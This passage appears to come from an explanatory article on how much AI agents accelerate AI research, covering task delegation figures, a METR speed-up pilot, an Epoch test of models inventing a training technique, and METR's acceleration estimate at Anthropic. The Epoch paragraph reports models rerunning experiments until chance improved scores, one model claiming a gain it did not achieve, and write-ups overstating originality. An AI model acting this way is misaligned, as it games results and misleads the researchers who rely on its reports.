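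These percentages cover only the tasks that staff chose to hand over, so they don't measure what share of all research AI could do. If researchers handed over harder tasks as the agents improved, the rise since March would understate the agents' progress. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 worth of AI a day, and that OpenAI still considers people central to AI development.

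An experiment can separate the effect of a better model from differences in the tasks. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned participants either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and asked them to make a training script run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours of their own time to match what the others achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speed-up. This was a small pilot with a single, measurable goal. Much of AI research is less well defined, and a faster programmer may still have to wait for experiments to finish.

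Coming up with a new method is harder. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an Epoch AI test in which two models tried to invent a training technique as good as one from a recent paper they hadn't seen. The human technique uses a model's own earlier mistakes to teach it. Each model had 3,000 hours on a GPU, the type of chip used for most AI training, and no internet access. It had to think of ideas, write the code, run the experiments and decide what to try next.

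GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 35% of the human technique's gain, but its method made training much slower. Epoch put the figure at 15% after adjusting for the slowdown. The improvement seems to have come from copying existing methods. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement, although the model reported one. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and their write-ups made the results look more original than they were. A researcher would have had to check everything, which would have taken up some of the time the AI saved.

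Newer models did better, but neither GPT-6 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.1 fully matched the human paper's results, even though the paper was probably in their training data. This suggests that good ideas aren't the only bottleneck, since the models also had trouble carrying out an idea that was already available to them. But this is only one research problem, and Owen and Bye think models from a year earlier would have scored far worse.

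METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* gives the broadest estimate. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026; RSI is recursive self-improvement) that METR found Anthropic's models had been improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times as fast. METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research and saw no bottleneck that would stop it from continuing. If the rate of improvement has doubled and AI accounts for more than half of the increase, Anthropic is progressing at least a third faster than it would without AI.

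This estimate is compatible with Epoch's poor results, because AI can speed up research a good deal by writing code and running experiments while people supply the ideas. It is harder to reconcile with the nearly straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index. METR's assessment covers a single company and includes unreleased models, so the public index may not show the acceleration yet. If Anthropic keeps up this pace and doesn't hold its models back for longer than it does now, its public scores should rise by nearly 30 points a year instead of about 14. The difference should be visible within months.
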